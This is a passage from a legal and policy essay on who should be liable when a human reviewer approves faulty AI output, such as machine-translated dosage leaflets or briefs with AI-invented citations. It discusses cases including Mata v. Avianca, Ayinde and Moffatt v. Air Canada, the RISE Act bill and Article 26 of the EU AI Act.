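The rule also sets a standard of competence. A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, be able to translate accurately and impartially with any specialised vocabulary, and follow accepted ethical principles. Unlike ISO 17100, the rule does not require a degree or a set number of years of experience. But the HHS Office for Civil Rights warns that employees' own assessment of their proficiency is not enough, so a hospital cannot simply ask a bilingual receptionist to approve its leaflets.

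When a machine translation requires human review, the letter allows staff to use it before that review only in an emergency, if no other language help is available. A qualified translator must then check it as soon as practicable. For texts that do not require human review, the letter advises providers to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. This guidance explains how the department reads the rule and does not bind the public.

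The rule is much less clear about what the reviewer has to do. The letter uses "reviewed", "proofread" and "checked" for the human step. ISO defines each of these words differently, and none of them means a second person comparing the translation with the source. The letter does state that the purpose is to ensure accuracy, which a translator could hardly do without consulting the original.

A label could make this clearer. ASTM F2575-23, the 2023 edition of an American translation standard, has labels that distinguish bilingually reviewed translations from unedited machine output. "Bilingually reviewed" is more specific than "reviewed" because it means that somebody worked with both languages. But like a signed statement that somebody compared the texts, the label can be true even if the translation gives the wrong dose.

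The label for unedited output works more like the warning to patients. It helps a hospital employee who can send the text to a translator. A patient at home who cannot read the original learns that the dose might be wrong but cannot check it.

### Choosing a machine or being handed its output

Standards describe how to check a machine translation, but they don't settle how much blame reviewers should bear for a draft they did not want. In *How can we manage the risks and liabilities associated with legal translation*, Panezi, a legal scholar, and O'Shea, a legal translator (2023), argue that the law should consider how the machine came to be involved. Translators who choose to use a machine exercise their professional judgement and typically bear the risk. Those who are asked to correct machine output have less control, especially over which system produced it, and can do little about that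 except refuse the job.

They do not specify how liability should differ. In the short term, they propose adding due diligence standards to the certification of machine-generated legal translations. In the longer term, they want liability rules that support the human expert. They also object to the popular phrase "human in the loop" because they think it misrepresents an expert whose work trains the systems, who corrects their mistakes, and who may have to take responsibility for the result.

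ISO once drew a similar line. Under a note in ISO 17100, a translator who uses a machine suggestion shown in their translation software is not post-editing. ISO deleted this note from the definition in 2017 and allowed for post-editing in software that shows translators both machine output and stored human translations. A court applying Panezi and O'Shea's distinction would therefore need a contract or job record to show who had decided to use the machine.

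Post-editors' known working conditions give their argument some support. ISO introduces machine translation as a solution for projects with "a very tight time frame and/or with a reduced budget". Clients often choose machine translation because of the deadline and the budget, and the post-editor then has to work within both.

The translation company Semantix instructs its revisers to compare every segment with its source, at an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, a 20-word sentence gets 36 to 48 seconds, which is plenty of time to compare two doses but too little to research an ambiguous clinical term. These figures are for revision at one company, and post-editors may have more or less time.

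There is less evidence on pay and on translators' power to refuse work. Panezi and O'Shea believe AI-assisted translation is already weakening translators' position in contract negotiations, but they give no figures on fees or on how often translators turn work down. A freelancer with many clients can refuse a bad job more easily than one who depends on a single agency.

These pressures also blur the distinction. A translator who accepts a fee and a deadline that only a machine makes possible has chosen the machine in a weak sense, while an experienced post-editor may know the client's system well and prefer this kind of work. Who picked the software is therefore only a rough guide to how much control the translator had.

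Control over the check seems a better basis for liability. The freelancer in the leaflet case did not choose the system, but could see both figures and change the wrong one. Not having chosen the system is a poor excuse for such an elementary error. The freelancer would have a much better excuse if the hospital had sent 200 leaflets and demanded them back the same afternoon, or if finding the error had required research for which the schedule left no time. Negligence law can already take such circumstances into account.

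Contracts can also limit what a translator is responsible for. Under Semantix's instructions, the translator is not responsible for segments that the client has locked. A post-editor could similarly agree to answer for numbers, names and omissions, but not for terminology that the client gave them no time to research. Like other contract terms, such a clause would not bind third parties such as patients.

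### Reviewers of briefs, diagnoses and benefit decisions

Translation is well suited to human review because the reviewer can check every sentence against a source text, the standards define the competence the reviewer needs, and the task has a recognised method. Reviewers still miss errors, as the Polish disciplinary cases show. People who approve other kinds of AI output usually lack at least one of these advantages.

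A lawyer who checks an AI-drafted brief can check only part of it against a source. They can look up each cited case to confirm that it exists, but no single document shows what the draft has left out, such as a later ruling that favours the other side. The competence required of lawyers is better defined than that required of translators, because lawyers generally need a licence to appear in court, while in many countries anyone can work as a translator. But the task of checking is less well defined for lawyers, who are responsible for the whole brief and have no widely used equivalent of ISO's definition of revision to tell them how much of the research to repeat.

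A radiologist who approves an AI diagnosis can look at the scan, but the scan does not settle the diagnosis in the way that the English leaflet settles the dose. Two competent radiologists may disagree about a shadow, and only a biopsy or the course of the illness may show who was right. Radiologists have specialist training, a licence and an established method for reading scans, but checking a machine's reading is a different task. The hospital has to decide whether the doctor should study the scan before seeing the machine's answer. Examining the whole scan afresh uses up much of the time saved, but a doctor who looks only at the areas the machine has marked cannot find what it overlooked.

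An official who approves a benefit decision may have none of the three advantages. If the system calculated a payment from fixed rules, the official can repeat the calculation from the claimant's file. If it produced a fraud risk score, the file contains no correct score to compare it with. There is no general professional qualification for this work, and the official may only have to accept or override a recommendation, without instructions on what to examine first. A benefits office could train its staff and specify which documents they must open, but they would still have nothing to compare the fraud score with.

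## The case for holding the person who signs liable

Lawyers and doctors often have no complete source to check AI output against, yet courts and regulators still hold them responsible for what they approve. Defenders of this rule argue that signing amounts to a promise, because the signer knows that a judge reading a signed brief, or a patient reading an approved leaflet, usually relies on the signer to have checked it. Clients also pay professionals, and states license them, because they can catch errors that lay people would miss. If signers could avoid responsibility by blaming their software, the promise would be worthless whenever the software was wrong.

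Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026), an article by the tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva, argues for holding the person who signs liable. Siva rejects the comparison between an AI system and a junior colleague because a junior colleague learns from correction and owes the firm loyalty. He classes AI as an instrument like a calculator, but one that produces a plausible falsehood when it fails instead of displaying an error. He therefore concludes that a lawyer who relies on AI without checking its output has failed at their own job, not at supervising someone else's.

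Siva builds on *United States v. Boyle* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court held that relying on an agent does not excuse a taxpayer who fails to meet a duty the law places on them personally. The Court distinguished between legal advice, on which a client may reasonably rely, and routine acts such as filing on time. Siva considers checking that a cited case exists to be routine, and wants effectively strict liability for tax practitioners who submit authorities that an AI system made up. Like Ansaldi's rule on elementary errors, the argument works well for citations and copied doses, but much less well for errors of judgment such as misreading a shadow on a scan.

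### Rule 11 and *Mata v. Avianca*

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper in a US federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The lawyer promises to have made that inquiry, not that the arguments are right, and a court cannot impose sanctions merely because a statement of law is incorrect.

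In June 2023, Judge Castel applied the rule in the federal case *Mata v. Avianca* to a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The plaintiff's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filings. LoDuca read the brief for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

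This review was almost purely nominal. Castel held that an inattentive inquiry might only be unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry at all was bad faith. The difference mattered because a court acting on its own initiative must find bad faith before it can impose sanctions, so a signer who checked and missed something is better protected than one who never checked. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough, but the lawyer first has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

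Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, jointly and severally, so the court could collect the whole sum from any of them. Schwartz was liable although he had not signed, and Rule 11 normally makes a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations. The lawyers had also stood by the cases after the airline said it could not find them, and LoDuca had lied to the court about being on vacation. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early. It is therefore hard to tell from *Mata* what the penalty would have been if the lawyers had only failed to check the cases.

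Later courts have reached similar results under existing law. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court sanctioned a lawyer who had used AI to draft much of a brief, failed to verify it and then answered the court's questions evasively. According to Siva, the court declined to create a special rule for AI because the rules already require accuracy and verification.

### *Ayinde* and relying on someone else's research

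In England, Sharp (2025) gave the High Court's judgment in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, which covered two cases about false citations. Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on them. They have the same duty when they rely on someone else's AI research, as they do when they rely on a trainee's work.

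In the first case, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that do not exist in a claim about accommodation for a homeless man. She denied using AI for her research, and the court never established where the cases came from. An earlier judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. Sharp found enough evidence to start proceedings for contempt of court but did not do so, partly because Forey was junior and there were questions about her supervision. The court referred Forey and the solicitor who ran the law centre to their regulators, having found the solicitor's response to the council's warnings inadequate.

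The second case involved a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and a related company. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to nonexistent cases. One of the invented rulings bore the name of the judge who was dealing with the application. The solicitor had not known the cases were fake, which ruled out contempt, but the court referred him to his regulator too.

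Some people who handled the documents escaped blame. The law centre's paralegal had followed her supervisor's instructions throughout. A barrister had read Al-Haroun's material and advised against the application without pointing out the false citations, but Sharp did not refer him to his regulator, partly because he had not put the material before the court. The court was most concerned with those who had presented the work as fit to rely on, as a signer does.

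These rulings enforce duties to the court and do not compensate anyone for a lost case. The *Mata* penalty went to the court, and Forey and the law centre paid the opposing side. A client who lost money because of a false citation would still have to bring a claim for negligence or breach of contract. In *Ayinde*, Sharp also placed some responsibility on people other than the signer, calling on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures against the misuse of AI and warning that courts would ask in future whether they had done so.

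### Guidance for lawyers and doctors

American bar guidance mostly applies existing duties to AI. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* cites a 2024 American Bar Association opinion under which lawyers remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. The Alabama opinion creates no new obligations, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). It holds solo practitioners to the same duties as large firms, though it accepts that their resources differ.

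Several states have gone further. Colorado Bar Association's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Colorado became the first US jurisdiction to add AI to its ethics rules for lawyers. According to State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*, a Florida lawyer who signs a pleading now represents that they verified the legal authorities in it, including any that AI produced. This is more specific than the reasonable inquiry that Rule 11 requires. A Florida lawyer who signs without verifying anything has made a false statement even if every case cited is real.

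California has found it harder to decide how much lawyers must check. Its first draft, quoted in ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*, would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment" on any output they used for a client. After public comments, State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked lawyers to exercise professional judgement about all uses of the technology but to verify only cited authorities. Lawyers can look up authorities, but verifying every sentence of a long summary could take as long as writing it. The amendments are still not final, and State Bar of California's *Public Comment* gives 12 January 2027 as the deadline for another round of comments.

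How much checking a lawyer must do is also disputed elsewhere. The ABA's opinion accepts that a familiar tool may need less checking. A critic in the National Law Review objects that developers keep updating these tools, so a lawyer's experience from last week may not predict how reliable the tool is today. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, includes a separate guideline on diligence and verification. Government lawyers face the same scrutiny as private ones. In November 2026, the US Justice Department's internal ethics office revealed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI, according to the ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026).

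Medical regulators take a similar position. The UK's General Medical Council tells doctors that they remain responsible for decisions they make using AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It says they should be able to explain why they followed a recommendation, and should document their reasons if they depart from it. Following a recommendation without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The Federation thus treats reasoning about the recommendation as part of the doctor's job, much as Rule 11 treats inquiry as part of the lawyer's.

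### From drug warnings to AI developers

The learned intermediary doctrine, a long-standing rule in American product liability law, shifts part of a manufacturer's responsibility to a professional. Its name comes from a 1966 federal appeals case, *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*. The manufacturer of a dangerous product must normally warn the people who use it. But patients can get a prescription drug only through a doctor, who knows their history and can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits. The manufacturer therefore meets its duty by adequately warning the doctor, who decides whether to prescribe the drug and what to tell the patient.

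Suppose a manufacturer warns doctors that a drug can damage the kidneys. If a doctor prescribes it to a patient with kidney disease without mentioning the risk, the patient's claim is against the doctor. If the manufacturer instead knew about the risk and left it out of the warning, the patient can sue the manufacturer, but usually has to prove that a proper warning would have changed what the doctor did.

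The doctrine covers only failures to warn, so a manufacturer remains liable for a contaminated batch however good its warnings were. It also depends on the doctor making a real decision. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a mass polio vaccination because no doctor had weighed the risks for each person. The manufacturer therefore had to make sure that warnings reached the people being vaccinated. By the same reasoning, a developer should not be able to avoid liability by pointing to a reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs without considering any of them.

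A US Senate bill would apply similar logic to AI. Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, developers would be immune from civil liability for errors that their product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to:

- publish a model card before deployment, describing the system's training data sources, test results, intended uses and limitations;
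- publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, types of failure and appropriate uses;
- update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material type of failure.

A developer that missed the 30-day deadline would lose its immunity for later harm caused by the delay. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. It would override state law where it applied, except for claims of fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

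The sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, presents the bill as a matter of professional responsibility. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) explains that professionals would keep their legal duty to verify the system's outputs and stand behind their advice. The bill itself does not create that duty; it removes one defendant and relies on existing malpractice law for the rest.

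The immunity goes well beyond the drug rule. A drug maker that warns doctors is protected only against claims about the warning, while a developer that published the right documents would be protected even if it built the system carelessly, as long as it was not reckless. The developer's warning would also be less useful to the professional. A doctor who knows that a drug harms people with kidney disease can identify those patients, but a translator who knows that a system sometimes drops decimal points still has to find the leaflet where it happened.

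In the leaflet case, the developer probably could not use the immunity. The bill defines a learned professional as someone a federal or state authority has licensed, certified or otherwise authorised to practise, and an American freelance translator usually needs no such authorisation. The patient is also not the translator's client. A developer of software for radiologists would have a much better chance of using the immunity. But the definition also requires that the professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools, so a patient could argue that the immunity does not apply when a radiologist has approved the machine's reading without looking at the scan. The bill does not specify whether this requirement applies to each use or only to the professional's general practice.

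The RISE Act was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025 but is not law. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, an undated page on a bill-tracking site, lists it as being with the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current two-year term ends in January 2027.

### A lawyer who cannot read the source

All these rules assume that the signer can judge the work. Wahler (2018), in *A Word Is Worth a Thousand Words*, describes a hypothetical lawyer who cannot. A Spanish-speaking client with little money hires a lawyer who reads only English. The lawyer runs Spanish documents through his firm's translation software to save the client the cost of a translator, and prepares the case from the results. The client loses, and after the deadline for an appeal has passed, a Spanish-speaking lawyer discovers a serious error in the translations.

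The client could sue for negligence, but the hardest part would be proving that her case would have gone better with a correct translation. Wahler considers the outcome of such a lawsuit uncertain, but thinks relying on software alone could breach the lawyer's duty. The fact that other lawyers do the same would be no defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying reliable radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a necessary precaution.

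Wahler's lawyer could not have found the error by reading the English text more carefully, because he could not tell from it what the Spanish said. The solicitor in *Ayinde*, by contrast, could have looked up each case in minutes. Machine translation has improved since 2018, so errors are rarer, but that does not help him find them. If he was at fault, it was for relying on a translation that nobody competent had checked.

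Wahler recommends that lawyers translate everything by machine first and then have a human translator review the result. She also suggests asking clients to consent to the method and requiring lawyers to file a sworn statement of human review for any document they substantially rely on. Cost is a reason to limit the review to those documents. Ethics rules forbid unreasonable fees, and a client might fairly complain about paying a translator for hundreds of pages that turn out to be irrelevant.

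This preserves the case for the signer's liability but changes what the signer promises. The lawyer can promise to arrange a competent check, but only the translator can promise to have compared the texts. Arranging the check is part of the lawyer's role as deployer, since he chose the software and decided how to use it. If the translator misses an error, the client faces the same problem as the patient in the leaflet case, because the person best able to find the mistake may be unable to pay compensation. Wahler thinks this is one reason clients sue lawyers rather than translators.

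### Control, time and money

Critics object that reviewers take the blame for a tool they did not design and often did not choose. Some call such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Defenders reply that signers do not need to control how the tool works, because they control whether its output goes out under their name. They can correct the draft, ask for a specialist or refuse to sign. This argument is convincing when signers can see the error, as in the leaflet. It is weaker for Wahler's lawyer, who could refuse to use the translation but could not correct it, and weaker still for an employee who would lose their job by refusing.

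Courts show little sympathy for lack of time. The law centre in *Ayinde* was an overstretched charity with a large caseload, but Sharp replied that limited resources could make it all the more important to maintain standards. She also called a lack of access to textbooks and paid databases marginal mitigation at best, because Forey could have searched a free website or visited a law library. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with false citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

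Defenders of signer liability say that professionals under time pressure should charge for proper checking and turn the job down if the client refuses to pay. Strict liability could help them insist on this, since it would be unwise to accept a large risk for a small fee. But insisting works only if other reviewers do too, because a hospital that can find someone willing to approve 200 leaflets in an afternoon doesn't need to pay for a slower check. Post-editors in particular often have little bargaining power.

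The last objection is that many signers cannot pay for the harm. The usual reply is insurance. Suppose the reviewer misses an error in one leaflet in 10,000, and each missed error costs a patient 100,000. A fair premium would be 10 per leaflet, which the freelancer could add to the fee. The hospital would then pay for the risk in advance, and the patient could recover the full loss instead of the 20,000 the freelancer can afford now.

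Many signers have no such cover. Wahler notes that few translators buy liability insurance, because they expect nobody will bother suing someone with so few assets. Lawyers are generally better insured, but most US states do not require them to be, and those who practise alone or in very small firms are the most likely to go without. A freelancer who skips the insurance can also charge the hospital less than one who buys it. The patient could be sure of recovering the full 100,000 from the signer only if the law required insurance for that amount.

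## The case for holding the deploying organisation liable

Supporters of deployer liability argue mainly that the deployer controls how the work is done. In the leaflet case, the hospital chose the translation system, let it handle dosage instructions, hired the freelancer, set the deadline and decided whether the English original would appear next to the translation on the screen. The freelancer controlled only how carefully they read in the time available. The hospital also keeps any savings from not commissioning full human translations, and it could pay the patient the full 100,000.

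Suppose that extra review time costs 4 per leaflet and prevents one overdose in every 10,000 leaflets, and that each overdose costs a patient 100,000. The extra time saves an average of 10 per leaflet, so a hospital that has to pay for the injuries will buy it. If the freelancer bears the loss instead, the hospital saves 4 per leaflet by refusing to pay for the extra time. The freelancer has little reason to work it unpaid, because someone who can lose at most 20,000 saves only 2 per leaflet by doing so.

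Deployer liability also means the hospital gains nothing from having someone sign without checking the work. If signing shifted the loss to the signer, the hospital would benefit even if the signer had read nothing. Because the hospital pays regardless of who signed, a review is worth its cost only if it catches errors.

### Employees, freelancers and duties the hospital cannot hand over

In English law, vicarious liability can already make the deploying organisation liable if the reviewer is its employee. The patient has to show that the reviewer was negligent and that the negligence was closely connected with the job. The connection is easy to show when the job is to approve leaflets. If the patient shows both, the hospital is liable even if it chose, trained and supervised the reviewer well.

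However, vicarious liability applies only if an employee was negligent. If the system makes an error that no reasonable reviewer would have caught, the patient has no claim against the organisation on this basis.

Vicarious liability also leaves a gap for freelancers. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered a doctor who had examined job applicants for a bank, many of whom accused him of sexual assault. The bank was not vicariously liable because the doctor was in business on his own account. He had other clients, charged a fee for each report and could refuse work. A freelance translator with several clients is in much the same position. An agency might still be liable for a post-editor who gets all their work from it, because courts extend vicarious liability to relationships "akin to employment". The gap gives deployers a reason to use freelance reviewers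 instead of employees, even though this does not make the review safer.

A non-delegable duty can make an organisation liable for a contractor's negligence. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the council remained responsible for her safety even though it had contracted out the lesson. Such a duty usually requires the claimant to be vulnerable, in the defendant's care and unable to control how the defendant provides that care. The contractor must also have been negligent in a task that was integral to that care.

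A hospital patient easily meets the conditions about vulnerability and care. Translating dosage instructions, unlike translating a map of the car park, is plausibly integral to the treatment, because the patient must understand them to take the medicine. Outside hospitals, schools and similar settings, a client is often owed no such duty. A company that orders a translated brochure, for example, has to rely on its contract.

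### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A deployer can also be liable for its own carelessness. The best-known example involving a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused a refund.

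Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

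The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline's contractual defence failed because it had described its terms but not supplied them. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* carries little weight as a precedent. Hedley called it a "low-level decision" with only a superficial analysis of the problem, though he expected many similar cases (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, mailing-list message, 2024). The lawyer Sookman regarded it as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Rivers, who decided the case, found the airline careless without examining how it had tested the chatbot, which comes close to strict liability.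 Air Canada had not told him what kind of chatbot it was.

*Moffatt* makes it harder for a deployer to avoid liability by blaming its AI system, but does not settle whether it can blame a human reviewer instead. Nobody at Air Canada reviewed the chatbot's answer before Moffatt read it. A hospital that hired a qualified translator to check an AI translation could argue that it had taken reasonable care.

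### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The operator protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident much worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the tank the operators relied on instead stayed full. The managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early newspaper reports still focused on human error.

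The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, has more in common with document review. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. Research shows that people handle sudden handovers badly, but because the autopilot met its standard, only the pilot could have failed under those rules. Similarly, if a rule treats an AI translation as safe once a human has reviewed it, every remaining error looks like the reviewer's failure.

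Elish does not think this happens with every automated system. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and the blame went to the manufacturer. She studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she expects these perceptions to influence official reports and the law.

The freelancer in the leaflet case is only partly comparable to the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instrument readings, because the freelancer could see the correct dose in the original. The cases are much closer if the hospital hid the original behind several clicks or allowed only seconds per page, as some organisations have done with other decisions.

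### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, records that the same Uber division had built the driving system and operated the car. Uber was therefore both developer and deployer.

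Several of Uber's decisions had made the car more dependent on Vasquez. Meyer (2019) reported that the company had disabled automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" and left it to the operator to intervene. Elish cites an estimate that the Volvo's own safety system would have stopped the car in time. According to Streetsblog USA, the team had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, and five months before the crash Uber had cut the number of test drivers per car from two to one. The NTSB also criticised the failure to address operators' "automation complacency", according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

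The authorities said Vasquez had been streaming a television show and looking down. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not determine what she was or that she was moving into the car's path. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause and listed Uber's safety procedures and oversight of drivers among the contributing factors, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

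In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors did charge Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", NHPR reported. Her lawyer replied that a crash was inevitable without a second employee in the car.

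But Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so the case is good evidence that a reviewer can take the criminal blame for a system their employer designed, but not that the reviewer will pay the compensation too. It is not surprising that Vasquez took the criminal blame rather than Uber, because it is easier to prove that one person looked away than that a staffing decision made five months earlier was a crime. If Vasquez was watching television, she also deserved some of the blame.

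Safety researchers have long argued against stopping an investigation at the operator. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on disasters such as the *Challenger* explosion to argue that accidents come from a combination of causes, including rushed work, poor incentives and weak internal controls. They criticise approaches to AI safety that shift control of risk to operators and users. They also warn that organisations can end up doing risk management for its own sake, whether or not it reduces risk. Nominal review fits this description well. Many of their examples are large engineering systems, though, and a dropped decimal point is much easier to trace than the causes of a shuttle explosion.

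### Liability sinks and proof that oversight works

The British doctor Tom Lawton and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in 2024. They warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", liable for an AI system's recommendations without enough understanding of how the system reached them or practical control over the process. In the usual arrangement, the system recommends a treatment and the clinician serves only as a "sanity check" but remains legally accountable for the decision.

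This worry is partly about money, and making the hospital liable protects a clinician's savings more than their reputation. An NHS trust normally pays for the negligence of the doctors it employs, but those doctors still face the finding of fault, a possible disciplinary case and the distress of having harmed a patient. A self-employed clinician without adequate cover could also have to pay the bill.

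The researcher Ben Green went further in a 2022 article on government algorithms. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which lets agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability. Green therefore proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

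If a public hospital had to meet this test, it could put wrong doses into a sample of leaflets and count how many its reviewers caught under the normal deadline. If they missed a third, the hospital could not claim that human review made the leaflets safe. Green was writing about whether governments should adopt algorithms, not about damages, but courts could apply the same idea by refusing to accept a sign-off as evidence of reasonable care unless the deployer had tested its review. Deployers would have to pay for this testing before any harm occurred, but a hospital can do it far more easily than a patient, who sees only one leaflet.

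### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places some of these responsibilities directly on deployers, but only for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Translating a leaflet is not among them, so the hospital's system would probably not count as high-risk.

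The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions for using the system, monitor it, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend its use.

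The duty to provide authority and support matters most for reviewers. An employer that gives a recruiter 500 automated rejections to approve in an hour would struggle to show that it had supported them. But deployers organise oversight around the measures the developer indicates, and Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee. If the developer's instructions are poor, the deployer may comply with most of its duties and still have a weak review. Article 26 also gives an injured person no right to compensation, though they could use a breach as evidence of carelessness.

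These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that keeping the original date would have raised costs. They did not change the wording of Article 26.

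The rules cover systems already on the market before these dates only if their design changes significantly, so a bank that keeps an old credit-scoring system unchanged might never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The new regulation also weakened a training duty that applies to all AI systems, including translation tools. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support this knowledge, but need not guarantee a particular level of it. The duty also covers other people who use AI on a deployer's behalf, so a hospital in the EU would have to give its freelance reviewer some support too.

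### Careless reviewers, small deployers and hidden errors

Reviewers still have reasons to read carefully when an organisation is liable for their mistakes, although critics worry that they will stop. Vicarious liability adds a defendant without releasing the employee, so the patient can still sue the reviewer. Under *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an English employer can also recover its loss from the employee, though employers rarely try. Regulators can still discipline doctors and lawyers, and the hospital can stop hiring a careless freelancer.

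The hospital can do this only if it notices the carelessness. Serious errors are rare, so a reviewer who reads nothing may have a clean record for months. Planting known errors would expose such a reviewer much sooner, and a hospital that expects to pay for missed errors itself has more reason to plant them than one that expects the reviewer to pay.

A more serious problem is that deployers can be small, such as a freelance translator or a lawyer like Wahler's. Making the deployer pay does not help a claimant when the deployer has the fewest assets. EU lawmakers cited the burden on smaller businesses when they relaxed the training duty.

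Supporters can reply that the law could require deployers to carry insurance. An insurer could charge less to an organisation that tests its reviewers and gives them enough time, while an individual reviewer can promise only to be careful. Some supporters might add that nobody should use AI for work whose risks they cannot cover. That rule is reasonable for a law firm that can hire a translator, but it might leave patients with no translation at all at a small clinic that cannot afford one.

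Deployers also cannot inspect the model they use, and testing its output reveals only the more common errors. Suppose the system gets one dose wrong in every 10,000 leaflets. A hospital that carefully checks 1,000 leaflets before buying the system would have about a 90% chance of finding no wrong dose. A later update could introduce new errors.

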